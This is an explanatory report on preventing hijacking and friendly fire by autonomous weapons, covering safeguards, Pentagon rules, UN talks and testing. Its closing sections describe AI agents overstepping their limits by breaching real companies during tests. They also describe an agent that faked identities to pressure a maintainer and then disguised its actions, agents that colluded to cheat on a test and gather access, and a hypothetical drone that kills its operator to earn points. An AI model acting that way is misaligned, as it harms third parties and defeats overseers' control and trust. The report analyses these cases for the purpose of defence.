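In the early hours of 22 December 2024, the cruiser USS Gettysburg fired two missiles at two US Navy F/A-18s returning to the aircraft carrier Harry S. Truman in the Red Sea. The first missile destroyed one jet after its two crew members ejected. The second passed one or two plane lengths behind the other jet. The ship had also targeted a third F/A-18 but didn't fire at it, according to Air Force Times (2025).

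The ship's crew had mistaken the jets for anti-ship missiles from the Houthis, the Yemeni group attacking the carrier's escorts. TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet*, an account of the Navy's investigation, reports that the Gettysburg's IFF had failed intermittently during the deployment, as had Link 16, the network that shares the positions of friendly ships and aircraft. The people on watch didn't know that the IFF was down. The Washington Times (2025) reports that they had just started their shift and that the jets appeared on their screens as unknown contacts.

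The IFF and the position network were supposed to be separate checks, but the crew's "expectation and false belief" that both worked weakened both at once. The ship had also reduced its radar coverage while a helicopter landed, and a radar plane overhead was having trouble with its own radar.

Nobody stopped the attack in time. The Gettysburg fired both missiles within about a minute, but the battle watch captain gave no order to hold or cease fire for almost five minutes after the first report. Somebody said "Stop shooting at us" over a voice circuit. Other calls to cease fire went unheard or ignored.

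The investigators concluded that the captain's decision to fire was wrong given all the information available. *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (U.S. Fleet Forces Command, 2025) also cites poor cohesion, too little joint training and a lack of "forceful backup" from others on the cruiser as causes. The ship had spent only seven of the previous 45 days with the strike group. The Navy later found the same IFF software problem on other ships and spent more than $55 million correcting faults in the Aegis weapon system.

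### Friendly fire in 2026

The clearest friendly-fire case of 2026 happened over Kuwait during the American war with Iran. Kuwaiti air defences mistakenly shot down three American F-15E fighters, according to *Three U.S. F-15s Involved in Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait; Pilots Safe* (2026), a 2 March statement from CENTCOM, the US command for the Middle East. All six crew members ejected safely, and Kuwait acknowledged the incident. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Aircraft Combat Losses in Operation Epic Fury* (2026), updated in October, still lists the aircraft as losses to friendly fire.

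CENTCOM doesn't appear to have published the cause of the F-15E shootdowns. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Aircraft Suspected of Shooting Down US F-15s* points to a fighter rather than a ground-based missile battery. The Aviationist's *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Allegedly Involved in F-15E Friendly Fire Incident* (2026) notes that both types of aircraft carry IFF and that no one has explained why the Kuwaiti pilot didn't identify the F-15Es first. If the reports are right, having a human in the cockpit didn't prevent the mistake.

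Two later cases are less certain. An American F-16 went down off Oman on 4 December. *Friendly Fire Believed Responsible for Downed F-16 Near Iran* (Gordon, 2026) reports that people familiar with the initial review believe another American fighter hit it. The pilot survived, and CENTCOM is still investigating. *Russian Mi-8 Lost on October 1 After Being Shot Down* (Militarnyi, 2026) attributes the loss of a Russian helicopter to a Russian Su-35 fighter, but there seems to be no official confirmation.

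None of these incidents is known to have involved a takeover. But the Patriot and Gettysburg cases suggest that an attacker who had loosened a weapon's permission might be able to wait for its IFF to fail instead of having to defeat it.

The drone's guard can protect against one such failure by testing its own equipment. Every minute, it could challenge a ground-station transponder that should always answer. If no reply came, the guard would block automatic fire and alert the operator. Operators should also see the state of every friendly-force check when they start a shift, so they don't depend on the previous shift to report faults.

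### Reporting the settings in force

The next safeguard is to notice the takeover, preferably before the first shot. The ground station could ask the drone for its settings, but after a takeover the fire-control computer might send back the approved settings while using different ones. The guard should therefore make the report:

1. The ground station sends the guard a new random number.
2. The guard reads the stored settings and the fire-control program directly from the computer's memory and calculates a fingerprint of them.
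3. The guard signs the fingerprint and the random number with a private key that the computer can't read.
4. The ground station checks the signature and compares the fingerprint with that of the approved version.

Engineers call this remote attestation. The random number prevents an attacker from replaying a report that the guard made before the change.

The report shows only what was in the memory the guard read. An attacker might leave an approved copy there and run an altered one from elsewhere, so the makers must ensure the computer can run only the copy the guard checks. The report also won't reveal a backdoor that was in the approved version from the start, or a change that a disloyal commander properly signed.

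The guard can catch some of those cases by monitoring the computer's behaviour. An unaltered fire-control program should never request a shot at the west bank while the approved area ends at the river. Even one such request is strong evidence of a fault, spoofing or a takeover. The guard should block the shot, keep the firing circuit open and raise an alarm.

### Alarms that people will believe

An alarm is useful only if operators trust it. In one of the weapon tests that GAO reviewed, operators ignored an intrusion alarm because it was always red. To avoid this, the ground station should check each permission change against the signed orders and alert the operator only when no order matches.

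As another illustration, suppose the unit's 50 drones each report every 20 seconds, for a total of 9,000 reports an hour, and an error produces a false mismatch in one report out of 10,000. The operators would get almost one false alarm an hour. If the station waited for two mismatches in a row from the same drone and the errors were independent, it would raise a false alarm only about once in 11,000 hours.

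Because the station waits for a second report and reports arrive every 20 seconds, it may need up to 40 seconds to confirm a change. In the earlier worked example, stopping the weapons after one minute instead of six reduced the hits on friendly targets from 45 to 7.5. To stop them within that minute, the operators might have only 20 seconds to understand the alarm and send the order, which is optimistic given how long it took in the Truman's strike group.

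If the settings change and the guard has received no signed order for the change, it should block fire at once, without waiting for the operators to investigate. Radio errors can't trigger this block by themselves, because the guard compares the settings with its signed orders on board.

Reports may also stop arriving, possibly because of jamming or because the attacker has disabled the transmitter. The station can't tell which, so it should treat a silent drone as unverified and warn friendly troops to stay out of the drone's range.

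### Five ways to stop a weapon

Recall, in which the operator sends a signed order to cease fire and return, is the most flexible way to stop a weapon. If the order goes to the fire-control computer, an attacker who controls that computer can discard it. Defense One's *Keeping Killer Robots on a Tight Leash* warned that a software "kill switch" works only if the communications link works and the system still responds to commands. The guard therefore needs its own receiver. Once the guard breaks the firing circuit, the attacker may still be able to fly the drone but can no longer shoot.

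Expiry works without any message, because a timer in the guard starts at take-off and blocks fire when the permission runs out, unless a signed renewal arrives first. But it is too slow to stop an attack that has begun. In the worked example, the weapons empty their magazines in eight minutes, so a permission with half an hour left would expire after they had fired everything. Expiry is more useful against an attacker who has quietly taken over the drones and is waiting for a column to pass. If the permission expires at 04:00, the guard will block fire on a column that crosses at 05:00.

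A limit on the number of shots acts faster. Defense One proposed "human circuit breakers", modelled on the rules that halt trading when share prices plunge. The guard could allow one shot and then require a person to authorise the next. In the worked example, 50 weapons that nobody stopped would hit 60 friendly targets if each fired four shots, but 15 if each fired one. But the limit would slow the unit's response to a real attack by many vehicles.

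A safe state is what the weapon does after losing contact. The patrol drone, for example, could stop firing and fly home. But the flight home may pass over friendly troops who can't tell whether the drone is dangerous, and an attacker who controls the autopilot may send it elsewhere. If the drone lands at once, the enemy could capture it. The guard can guarantee only that the drone won't fire its weapon, so the unit has to plan where it should fly or land for each mission.

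Physically disconnecting the weapon is the surest way to protect friendly forces. A switch that cuts the cable between a computer and a launcher works whatever the software does. Defense One notes that Patriot operators in 2003 could disable the system by hand to prevent more shootdowns because they were next to it. Nobody can reach a switch on a drone in flight, so the last resort is to shoot the drone down, which requires defences that the attacker doesn't control.

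### The enemy can use the stop command too

One objection to a stop command is that it gives the enemy another command to exploit. Like any other false tightening order, a false stop could disarm the drones just before an attack, and a more effective guard would disarm them more completely.

Whether the stop command is still worthwhile depends on how often takeovers and false stops happen and how much harm each does. In the worked example, an unstopped takeover leads to 60 friendly hits, and stopping it after one minute prevents 52.5 of them. If a false stop let the enemy through and led to the loss of 20 vehicles, the command would save vehicles overall as long as there were more than about two takeovers for every five false stops. If soldiers with anti-tank weapons also guarded the crossing and only five vehicles were lost per false stop, one takeover for every ten false stops would be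 enough.

The limits on other tightening changes also reduce the harm from a false stop, because one operator's key can stop only ten drones. The unit still needs another way to defend the crossing until the drones can fire again. Without one, its commanders will be tempted to disable the stop command.

The other objection is that a jammed weapon can't receive a stop command. Jamming is also one of the main reasons for making weapons autonomous. Americans for Responsible Innovation, which proposed the five-second decision window, says the strongest operational case for autonomy is in environments where communications are denied, but warns that people can't recall a weapon operating there.

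The guard could permit fire only while signed renewals keep arriving, but then the enemy could disarm the drone by jamming the renewals, without needing to steal a key.

The owner has to choose between these risks in advance, as with the length of a permission. The right choice depends on how much harm the weapon could do alone and on who would die if it did not fire.

### A ship's gun, a loitering munition and a drone swarm

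These differences lead to different safeguards for three kinds of weapon.

| Weapon | If it loses contact | Main way to stop it | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ship's gun against missiles | Keep firing, within fixed limits | A switch that cuts power to the gun | The crew may not realise in time that they need it |
| Loitering munition | Continue only until a short timer runs out, then disarm | The timer and a fixed no-fire map | It may hit one wrong target before the timer runs out |
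| Drone swarm | Stop firing and return by a planned route | Stop orders that drones pass to each other, and a shot limit on each drone | Jamming can disarm many drones at once |

The crew can reach the gun and connect it to its controls by cable, so an enemy can't jam the stop command. Losing the ship's data network shouldn't disable the gun, because a missile may be seconds away. A guard could still stop the gun from firing along the carrier's landing path or at anything too slow to be a missile. The Gettysburg fired missiles rather than a gun, but the incident shows that having a stop switch isn't enough. Any member of the watch should be able to use the switch without first convincing the captain, even though a mistaken stop during a real attack could lead to the loss of the ship.

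A loitering munition usually destroys itself with its target, so someone who takes one over can cause at most one strike. It may also have no radio, in which case it cannot be recalled and its safeguards have to be on board before launch. These could be little more than a timer, a position sensor and a switch that arms the warhead. When the timer runs out, the munition should disarm itself and come down in an area the unit has chosen. A disarmed munition can still hurt someone when it falls, but it would do far less harm than one with a live warhead.

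A swarm is the hardest case because its drones exchange information and might spread a false setting to each other. A stop order can spread the same way. Suppose jamming leaves each of ten drones with a 30 percent chance of receiving the order from the ground. If these chances are independent, there is a 97 percent chance that at least one drone receives the order and can pass it on. The real chance would be lower because one strong jammer would affect all ten drones together.

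Each drone's guard should check the signature on the order for itself, in case the drone that relayed it is under the attacker's control. Each drone should also have its own shot limit. If a central program counted the shots for the whole swarm, an attacker who took over that program could reset the count, and every drone could keep firing.

After a swarm has stopped, its owner has to decide which drones can fly again. If the guards' signed reports show that only two drones had unapproved settings, the others may be able to return to the front within hours, once investigators know how the attacker got in. Without those reports, the owner might have to take every drone apart.

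## Deciding whether a weapon is secure enough to field

Suppose the drone unit now has signed orders, two-person approval, verified software and a separate guard on each drone. An official who didn't design the drones still has to decide whether they may go to the front, and will hear from a manufacturer that wants to sell them and a commander who wants to use them. The official needs the results of checks that the drones could have failed, because assurances that the drones are secure are of little use.

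### What to ask for

| Evidence | Example of a pass | Example of a fail |
|---|---|---|
| A map of every route to the firing permission | Outsiders spend a week looking for routes that aren't on the map and find none | The map shows the signed mission files but omits the maintenance laptop |
| Red-team results against the permission itself | Testers with a technician's login try for six weeks to make a drone accept an unapproved area, and can't | Testers take over an operator's console, and nobody asks them to change a setting |
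| Proof that the safeguards are independent | Testers get full control of the fire-control computer, and the guard still blocks every forbidden shot | The guard and the computer take updates from the same server |
| A limit on how many drones share one weakness | No key, console or update can reach more than ten drones before somebody checks the result | One update reaches all 50 drones overnight |

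The official should check the map first, because a red team that works from an incomplete map may never attack the routes it omits. Somebody from outside the programme should walk through the workshop and compare the equipment with the map. For software, the official can ask for a record that the Pentagon has required since September. According to MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development*, developers must list the AI models, versions and significant datasets they used to generate or test a program. If one of those models is later found to be compromised, investigators will know which weapons to examine.

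The red team should try to change the weapon's firing permissions. On a test range, for example, it could try to make an unarmed drone aim at a vehicle outside the approved area. The testers should start with several kinds of access, such as a captured drone, a technician's login and the supplier's release server. The official deciding whether to field the weapon also needs to know what the testers were forbidden to attack.

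It is harder to prove that two devices are independent, because they may share a dependency nobody thought of. Engineers can list what both devices rely on, including power, clocks, keys, third-party code and the people who sign updates, and then make each item fail in turn. If any single failure allows a forbidden shot, the drone does not have the two independent safeguards its makers claimed.

A commander can use the harm formula to limit how many drones share a weakness. With the earlier illustrative figures, a drone that nobody stops fires four shots and hits 1.2 friendly targets on average. If the brigade could lose 12 vehicles and still hold the river, no single weakness should affect more than ten drones. The guard's one-shot limit lowers the average to 0.3 hits and raises the maximum to 40 drones, as long as the weakness doesn't affect the guards too. These are averages, so a cautious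 commander would set the maximum lower.

Shared software makes this limit hard to meet. The unit can install updates on ten drones at a time, but a flaw already in the program is in all 50 drones. The official would have to require different software in some of the drones or rely on the guards to contain the damage.

### What Directive 3000.09 requires

In the United States, the main rule for this decision is Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, on autonomy in weapons. It requires three senior officials to approve most autonomous weapons before formal development and again before fielding. The officials who approve fielding are the under secretary for policy, the under secretary for acquisition, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff.

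The directive ties the strength of a weapon's protection to the possible consequences of an unintended engagement or of "unauthorized parties interfering with the operation of the system". The 2012 edition referred to losing control to unauthorised parties, which is narrower because an enemy can interfere with a weapon without controlling it.

Before the weapon is fielded, the reviewers must verify that it has tamper protection and cybersecurity measures, and that its tests accounted for possible enemy action. They must also confirm that someone will monitor changes in the weapon's surroundings, data and use that could cause failures. Programmes must repeat cyber tests during development and test later changes to make sure they haven't weakened critical safety features.

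Testers must show that engineers can reprogram the weapon quickly enough to correct unintended behaviour. This requirement can weaken security because an attacker could use the same fast route, so the official should ask who has access to it and what checks apply in an emergency.

The directive's standard is an acceptable level of risk, and it states that the lowest possible risk would mean never firing. It doesn't set a number for "acceptable", require red teams to attack the firing permission or safeguards to be independent, or limit how many weapons can share a flaw. Reviewers could demand all of this because protection must match the possible consequences, but they could also approve, for example, 50 drones that share one radio key.

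Some weapons are exempt from the senior review but must still be tested. They include semi-autonomous weapons and supervised systems that defend bases, crewed ships or deployed uncrewed vehicles. The directive doesn't cover mines. Commanders need approval to modify an exempt weapon to operate outside its exemption, but that rule doesn't stop an attacker. If a software setting could switch a supervised weapon to an unsupervised mode, the approving official should ask for the same evidence as for an unsupervised weapon.

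The boundary can also be unclear. Just Security describes a drone swarm sent to attack a particular formation of tanks, but the tanks scatter before the drones arrive. If the swarm then hunts for individual tanks, it is uncertain whether it is still attacking a target group that a person selected. That could determine whether the swarm needs the senior review.

The deputy defense secretary can also waive the review in cases of urgent military need. In 2019, about seven years after the review was created, a Pentagon spokesperson told Breaking Defense that no weapon had yet been required to go through it, so there was little evidence of how strictly officials would apply it.

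### The overdue update

President Trump ordered a new version of the directive in June, in the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026). It was due by 3 September but wasn't public on 5 December, so outsiders can't tell whether the Pentagon has finished it or what it would change. After this update, the Pentagon must review the directive every year.

The memorandum's security rule goes further than the 2023 directive in one respect. It bars any company or adversary from having the ability to disable, degrade or materially modify an AI system that American forces depend on without the government's knowledge and approval. This comes close to a ban on takeovers, but a government insider could still carry one out.

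The Pentagon is to enforce the rule "through contractual clauses or other means". The other means matter more, because a contract can bind a supplier but won't stop a hostile state. For the drone unit, they would include keys that the supplier doesn't hold and updates that the military installs itself.

The memorandum also ordered standard methods for testing and verifying national security AI within 120 days, by 3 October. Officials may keep some of these methods secret. If the methods include test attacks on a weapon's stored limits, they could fill one of the gaps in the directive.

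Mike Horowitz, a former Pentagon official who helped write the 2023 directive, saw "a lot more continuity here than change" in the memorandum, according to Breaking Defense. He noted that the Pentagon had already announced an update to the directive. But the memorandum tells agencies to remove unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment, and the Pentagon will have to decide in the new directive which existing reviews count as unnecessary.

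### Hacking and the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons

Countries discuss autonomous weapons mainly under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty with 128 member states. In 2019 its members endorsed 11 guiding principles. Under one of them, states that develop or acquire such weapons should consider physical security, cybersecurity against hacking and data spoofing, and the risk that terrorists might obtain the weapons. But the principles aren't binding, and a state could follow this one without doing anything to reduce the risks.

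A group of government experts has since drafted parts of a possible agreement. The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), dated 18 December, includes much of what people in this field call a firing permission. Under the draft, states should limit the types of target, the duration, the area and the number of engagements, and they should be able to deactivate a weapon in time.

The draft has no clause on hacking. The closest clause would prevent a weapon from significantly changing its own mission parameters "without human intervention", for example by learning during a mission. If a hacker moved the permitted area across the river, that would be human intervention, so it wouldn't breach this clause. It would conflict with another clause, which calls for a responsible chain of command, but that clause doesn't cover securing the weapon against people outside the chain.

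The omission weakens the other limits. In August the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC, 2026) called the group's draft a sufficient basis for treaty negotiations and proposed adding a ban on autonomous weapons that target people directly. A weapon could comply with that ban when its owner fields it and violate it the next day, after somebody adds people to its target list.

The experts adopted their final report by consensus on 4 September 2026, according to a United Nations transcript. The treaty's members then met in Geneva for a five-day review conference, which ended early on 21 November. Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026) reports that they agreed to spend two years working out an international instrument and left open whether it would be binding. Some delegations objected to the word "negotiate", so the mandate uses "develop", according to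 Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*.

About 100 countries wanted binding rules soon, while the United States, Russia and Israel opposed the proposed approach, according to Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*. Decisions need consensus, so any of these three could block a treaty. A clause on securing weapons might be easier to agree on than a ban, because every army wants control of its own weapons. But compliance would be difficult to verify, because no state will show its rivals how it secures its weapons.

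### Whether the law already requires security

Existing law may already require some protection. Article 36 of the First Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions obliges member states to determine whether international law would prohibit the use of a new weapon in some or all circumstances. The United States hasn't joined the protocol, but its directive also requires a legal review.

The case for a duty to secure autonomous weapons rests on the ban on indiscriminate weapons. The experts' draft would prohibit using an autonomous weapon if its user can't anticipate and limit its effects as the law requires. If a state knows that anyone with a cheap transmitter can redirect its drones at a town, it can hardly claim to be able to limit their effects.

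A state could argue that every computer has flaws and that the hacker is responsible for the attack. This argument is persuasive if nobody could reasonably have found the flaw, but much less so if testers reported it and the state fielded the weapon anyway. On this view, the state's duty is to take reasonable care, and a written record of tests and repairs would be the best evidence that it did.

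Such a duty would do more for civilians than for an army's own soldiers, who are the people at risk in the main scenario considered here. The law of armed conflict chiefly protects civilians, prisoners and the wounded, and it barely addresses an army's accidental fire on its own troops. Their protection depends mostly on national rules such as Directive 3000.09.

### What a clean test can't show

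Test attacks can prove that a weapon has a weakness but not that it has none, because other testers, or the same testers with more time or access, might find one that was missed.

Suppose the official thinks there is a 50 percent chance that a serious route to the permission remains, and that the red team would find such a route 60 percent of the time. If the team finds nothing, the chance that a route remains is

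(0.5 × 0.4) / (0.5 × 0.4 + 0.5) ≈ 29 percent.

If a second, equally good team also fails, the chance falls to about 14 percent, provided its misses are unrelated to the first team's. A second team with the same tools and training would probably overlook the same things, so the official should choose one with different experience.

The 60 percent is the least reliable number in this illustration. One way to estimate it is to plant ten known flaws in a test version of the drone and see how many the team finds. If the team finds six, it catches roughly 60 percent of flaws of that kind. Real flaws may be harder to find, because planted ones are designed to be found.

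Ordinary reliability testing can mislead the official in another way. If a drone makes no wrong shots in 300 randomly chosen trials, the official can be about 95 percent confident that its error rate under those conditions is below 1 percent. But a drone with the yellow-panel backdoor could pass all 300 trials.

Mathematical proof can rule out whole classes of attack, as it did for parts of DARPA's helicopter, but only while its assumptions hold. Test results also go out of date, because they apply only to the version the testers attacked and the tools they had, and AI is making those tools better. An approval should therefore have an expiry date, as a firing permission does.

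### Fewer independent testers

The official also has to ask who did the testing. Even an excellent team at the manufacturer has a reason to stop looking once the results are good. The Pentagon's independent testing office, DOT&E, exists partly to correct for this. Hegseth's order of May 2025 cut it to 30 civilians, 15 military staff and one senior leader, about half its earlier size. The cuts leave fewer people to notice a flawed weapon, though GAO's criticism of them doesn't show that one has reached the field as a result.

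Cheap drones may lose the most oversight from DOT&E. Under the 2023 directive, DOT&E approves operational test plans for major acquisition programmes and others on its oversight list. An inexpensive drone is unlikely to count as a major programme, so DOT&E would approve its plan only if the drone were on that list, which GAO says has become shorter. The military service that wants the drone must still test it. But some testing after later software changes happens only as DOT&E directs, and a smaller office can direct less of it.

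The National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt* describes a Senate proposal for a robotic and autonomous systems command with its own budget and operational test authority. Testers inside such a command would understand drones well and could work quickly, but they would answer to a commander whose job is to get drones into service. If the proposal becomes law, an outside red team should still test the firing permission and report its results directly to the approving official.

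### Field now or wait

An army that delays a weapon until it is perfectly secure may lose soldiers whom the weapon would have saved. Hegseth, the most prominent advocate of speed, said in September that "the pace of war is changing faster than the process to support it," according to The Straits Times, which attributes about 70 percent of Russian casualties in Ukraine to drones. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reports that his staff want the new command to reach initial capability by 1 October 2027.

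Hegseth has already applied this reasoning to weapons that shoot down drones. In a memo signed on 28 September, he told officials to weigh the risk of delay alongside the risk of using such a system, according to ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment*. Legal reviews should take ten days, and a service may not repeat a safety review for the same system and use unless a material change creates new risk. A follow-up memo of 5 November, obtained by Vincent (2026, *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance*), requires officials to record any delay or denial as a "risk of inaction".

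These memos don't replace Directive 3000.09, and many counter-drone systems aren't autonomous. But the same approach could weaken security reviews of autonomous weapons. An official who must justify every refusal has a reason to approve doubtful cases, unless approvals require equally careful justification. The definition of a material change would also matter, since a small software update can alter what a weapon fires at.

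In a letter to Hegseth on 12 June, Senator Ruben Gallego warned that weakening the directive's safeguards could lead to friendly fire and civilian deaths (Gallego, 2026). He added that an enemy might cause such an incident deliberately, so that the country hosting American forces would restrict their bases or flights. If one wrong shot could achieve that, a limit of ten drones per weakness would give little protection. Jack Shanahan, who founded the Pentagon's Joint AI Center, said that "speed without proper test and evaluation is a catastrophe waiting to happen," as quoted by Puresource News.

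Both sides describe real losses, and an approving official can compare them. Suppose, for illustration, that full testing of the 50 patrol drones takes six months and that the brigade loses two more vehicles a month without them. Suppose also that an enemy has a 20 percent chance of taking over the untested drones in that time, and that nobody would stop the attack.

| Choice for the next six months | Vehicles the drones save | Expected friendly hits from a takeover |
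|---|---|---|
| Wait | 0 | 0 |
| Field all 50 | 12 | 12 |
| Field ten at the busiest crossing | 6 | 2.4 |

Fielding all 50 drones gains nothing on average and risks losing 60 vehicles in one night. Fielding ten is the best choice here because the busiest crossing accounts for half the losses and an attacker can reach only ten drones. The advantage of fielding ten would shrink if the drones' usefulness varied less along the river. If the brigade were about to be overrun, the official might reasonably field all 50.

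The counter-drone memo allows temporary and conditional approvals when tests suggest a low or manageable risk, and the ten drones could be approved this way. The approval should lapse after six months unless the official has received the missing evidence. Six months without incident wouldn't justify fielding the other 40, because an enemy who had found a flaw might leave the ten alone and wait until the rest were fielded.

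## What comparisons with runaway AI show

When a drone fires on its own side, the troops under fire can't tell why. An enemy may have changed its firing permission, a part may have broken, or an AI system in the weapon or its command post may be pursuing something nobody ordered. The last danger, often called runaway AI, is the most familiar because of films, and people tend to describe the other two as if they were runaway AI too. The weapon's owner has to distinguish the three causes, because a lock that stops an enemy from changing the firing permission won't stop a part from breaking.

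| | Takeover | Malfunction | Runaway AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who intends the harm | An enemy or an insider | Nobody | No person, though the system's actions serve some aim |
| Do the settings look normal? | Usually not, unless an insider approved the change or a backdoor came with the software | Usually yes | Yes, unless the system has changed them |
| Response to a safeguard | The attacker looks for a way round it | None | The system may find a way round it |
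| Safeguards that help most | Signatures, two-person approval, reports of the settings in force | Inspection, physical stops, defect reports from other users | Limits outside the AI's reach, tests of its behaviour, live monitoring |

The patrol drone's separate guard can help in all three cases, because it blocks a forbidden shot whatever made the fire-control computer order it.

### The gun at Lohatla

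On 12 October 2007 a South African battery was firing eight 35mm anti-aircraft guns, set in a row 20 metres apart, at ground targets on the Lohatla training range. The gun at the right-hand end jammed, and technicians repaired it while the others kept firing. When its crew started again, the gun swung all the way to the left and fired along the row, killing nine soldiers and injuring 15. The defence minister, Mosiuoa Lekota, described the accident to parliament in *M Lekota on accident during operation Seboka* (2007).

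The crews had set all eight guns to manual, and no computer was choosing the gun's targets. In manual mode, a crew aims its gun and then clamps the barrel in place. In the guns' other mode, a computer would have kept the barrels inside preset boundaries, much as a permitted area confines the patrol drone. Early coverage, such as The Register's *Cannon runs amok, kills nine fleshies* (2007), raised the possibility of a software glitch.

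A board of inquiry blamed a mechanical failure. Semono (2008), in *Lekota*, reports that a connection between a selector lever and the gearbox that turns the gun had broken. A pin had already failed on a similar gun in another country, but the manufacturer hadn't told South Africa. Ten of the army's 48 guns had sheared pins, so a row of eight would contain one or two on average.

*Software acquitted* (Engelbrecht, 2008) reports that the board and the police ruled out both software and negligence. Richard Young, the head of a defence technology company, was sure there had been negligence. He had heard that the gun lacked its end-stops, which should have kept it from turning outside a set arc and cut its electrical and hydraulic power. The full report might settle the point, but *RELEASE LOHATLHA REPORT*, an opposition party's statement on Politicsweb, says the military still hadn't published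 it when a later minister confirmed that it was complete.

Accounts of the burst differ too. Mail & Guardian's *Lohatla gun tragedy followed technical repairs* (2007) gives 15 to 20 shots in an eighth of a second, which would be at least 7,200 shots a minute from one barrel, more than ten times this type of gun's normal rate. Engelbrecht's figure of eight shells in two seconds is easier to believe, but two seconds is still too short for anyone to reach a switch.

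Signed orders and two-person approval would have made no difference at Lohatla. The soldiers needed a physical stop on the gun, a check of its gearbox before live firing, and a warning from the manufacturer about the failure abroad.

### The drone that never killed its operator

In May 2023 Colonel Tucker Hamilton, the US Air Force's chief of AI test and operations, told a London conference about a drone in a simulation that was assigned to destroy anti-aircraft missile sites. A human operator had the final say on each strike. In his account, the drone earned points for destroying sites, and it killed the operator because the operator's vetoes kept it from earning points. After its trainers penalised killing the operator, it destroyed the communications tower that carried the vetoes.

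None of this happened, even in a simulation. Hamilton later said he "mis-spoke" and had been describing a thought experiment from outside the military, according to The War Zone's *Air Force Colonel Now Says Drone That Turned On Its Operator Was*. Full Fact's *The US Air Force has denied that an AI-powered drone ‘attacked’ operators* (2023) quotes an Air Force spokesperson denying that the service had run any such simulation.

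Hamilton still called the outcome plausible, and a badly designed score could favour it. Suppose a drone finds ten missile sites worth ten points each and the operator vetoes three. The drone scores 70 if it obeys and 100 if it kills the operator and strikes every site. A 20-point penalty for killing the operator reduces the 100 to 80, which is still more than the drone scores by obeying. A 50-point penalty makes killing the operator worse than obeying, but the drone can still score 100 by destroying the tower, which carries no penalty.

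The designers could award points only for strikes the operator approved, so that the drone would gain nothing by silencing the operator. This would be simpler than also penalising attacks on the tower, which would leave the designers to think of the next loophole.

The story also depends on a drone that can fire at its operator without anyone's approval. The War Zone asked why the designers would only deduct points for attacking friendly forces when geofencing or other means could prevent such attacks. The patrol drone's guard would block the shot using a stored no-fire area around the ground station, whatever score the fire-control software had learned to maximize.

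Bächle and Bareis (2025), in *The Realities of Autonomous Weapons*, describe weapons completely beyond human control as largely "a conceptual possibility". The patrol drone couldn't behave like the one in the story, because its trained model labels vehicles and cannot work out that an operator stands in its way. The danger grows if the weapon, or the command post above it, uses AI that can plan.

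### What AI models did during tests in 2026

AI systems that can plan have since done things nobody ordered, though not with weapons. In September 2026 Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which its Claude models entered outside organisations' systems during hacking tests. In each test, a model had to find a hidden piece of information on a fictional target. The prompts described a setting without internet access, but a configuration mistake had left the connection open.

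Anthropic found that the models were reckless, pursuing the task even when this could do harm, and that their reasoning was biased towards treating real systems as simulated ones. It found no attempt by the models to hide what they had done and no goal beyond the exercise. Anthropic also gave METR, an independent research group, broad access to investigate, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic reports fourth cybersecurity incident with early version of Claude*.

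Other developers had similar incidents. *Meta says its AI model breached a third-party company during testing* (CBS News) describes one at Meta, and *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap* (Sabin, 2026) reports that Google's Gemini broke into three companies. Google says Gemini stopped each time it recognised that the systems were real (Yeni Şafak, *Google confirms AI model breached three real companies in May test*).

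The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) saw something closer to deception. Its *Incident Report* describes unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations in 10 of 122 test runs. In the most serious sequence, an agent (an AI model that carries out a task over many steps) created fake identities to pressure a software maintainer into accepting malicious code. When somebody challenged the agent, it edited its earlier activity to look harmless. The maintainer refused the code, and AISI found no resulting harm. Most of the actions came from a Claude model. Anthropic's assessment found no concealment, but it doesn't cover this incident.

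The largest incident involved OpenAI's agents. According to the company's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), agents that were meant to work separately found a way to exchange messages, then broke into OpenAI's research systems and those of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. They were mostly trying to cheat on a difficult test, but some set aside their own tasks to gather access that might help the group.

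The targets in these accounts were companies, software platforms and programmers, and none of the accounts describes a weapon. Anthropic, OpenAI and AISI were also running the models with some of their usual safeguards off, on tasks that called for hacking. AISI's rate of 10 in 122 therefore can't be used to estimate how often an AI agent would exceed its instructions in a military command post. But unlike the 2023 story, the incidents are real cases of software going beyond its instructions.

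### Where the comparison holds

Scharre defined a loss of control as a system no longer behaving as its operator intends. The causes he listed included hacking, malfunctions and unexpected interactions with the surroundings. To keep control, an operator has to be able to predict what the system will do and correct it when the prediction fails. The prediction can fail because of a takeover, a broken gearbox or a runaway planning system. In each case, a column under fire needs the weapon stopped before anyone looks for the cause.

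Units with identical hardware or software also tend to fail together. In one of Anthropic's incidents, four separate runs of the same model all attacked a real company with the same name as the fictional target.

People can intervene too late for different reasons. At Lohatla nobody could have reacted in time. The runs in Anthropic's incidents lasted between about 10 and 34 hours, which was long enough to react, but nobody noticed. Anthropic did not discover one January incident until August. OpenAI found that a monitoring system it now uses would have paged its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. AISI had an alarm and ended every run within an hour of the alert, but the behaviour had begun three days earlier.

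A gun therefore needs a stop that works without a person. If a planning program goes wrong over hours, a good alarm and someone able to halt the program may be enough, as long as it can't fire a weapon in the meantime.

### Where the comparison breaks down

Authentication is the main defence against a takeover, but it is useless against a system that misbehaves while holding valid authority. If the patrol drone's own software goes wrong, there is no false order to reject, and the unit cannot end the problem by revoking a stolen key or arresting a spy.

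The AI incidents also differed in timing from random mechanical failures, such as the shearing of a worn pin, and from attacks, which are timed to do harm. Hard tasks seem to have prompted the worst behaviour. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 problems in its test, and those 198 accounted for 93 percent of the problems that the agents discussed on their message board. AISI also thought that near-impossible tasks encourage agents to overstep their limits, though some of its agents did so even when they had what they needed to solve the task properly.

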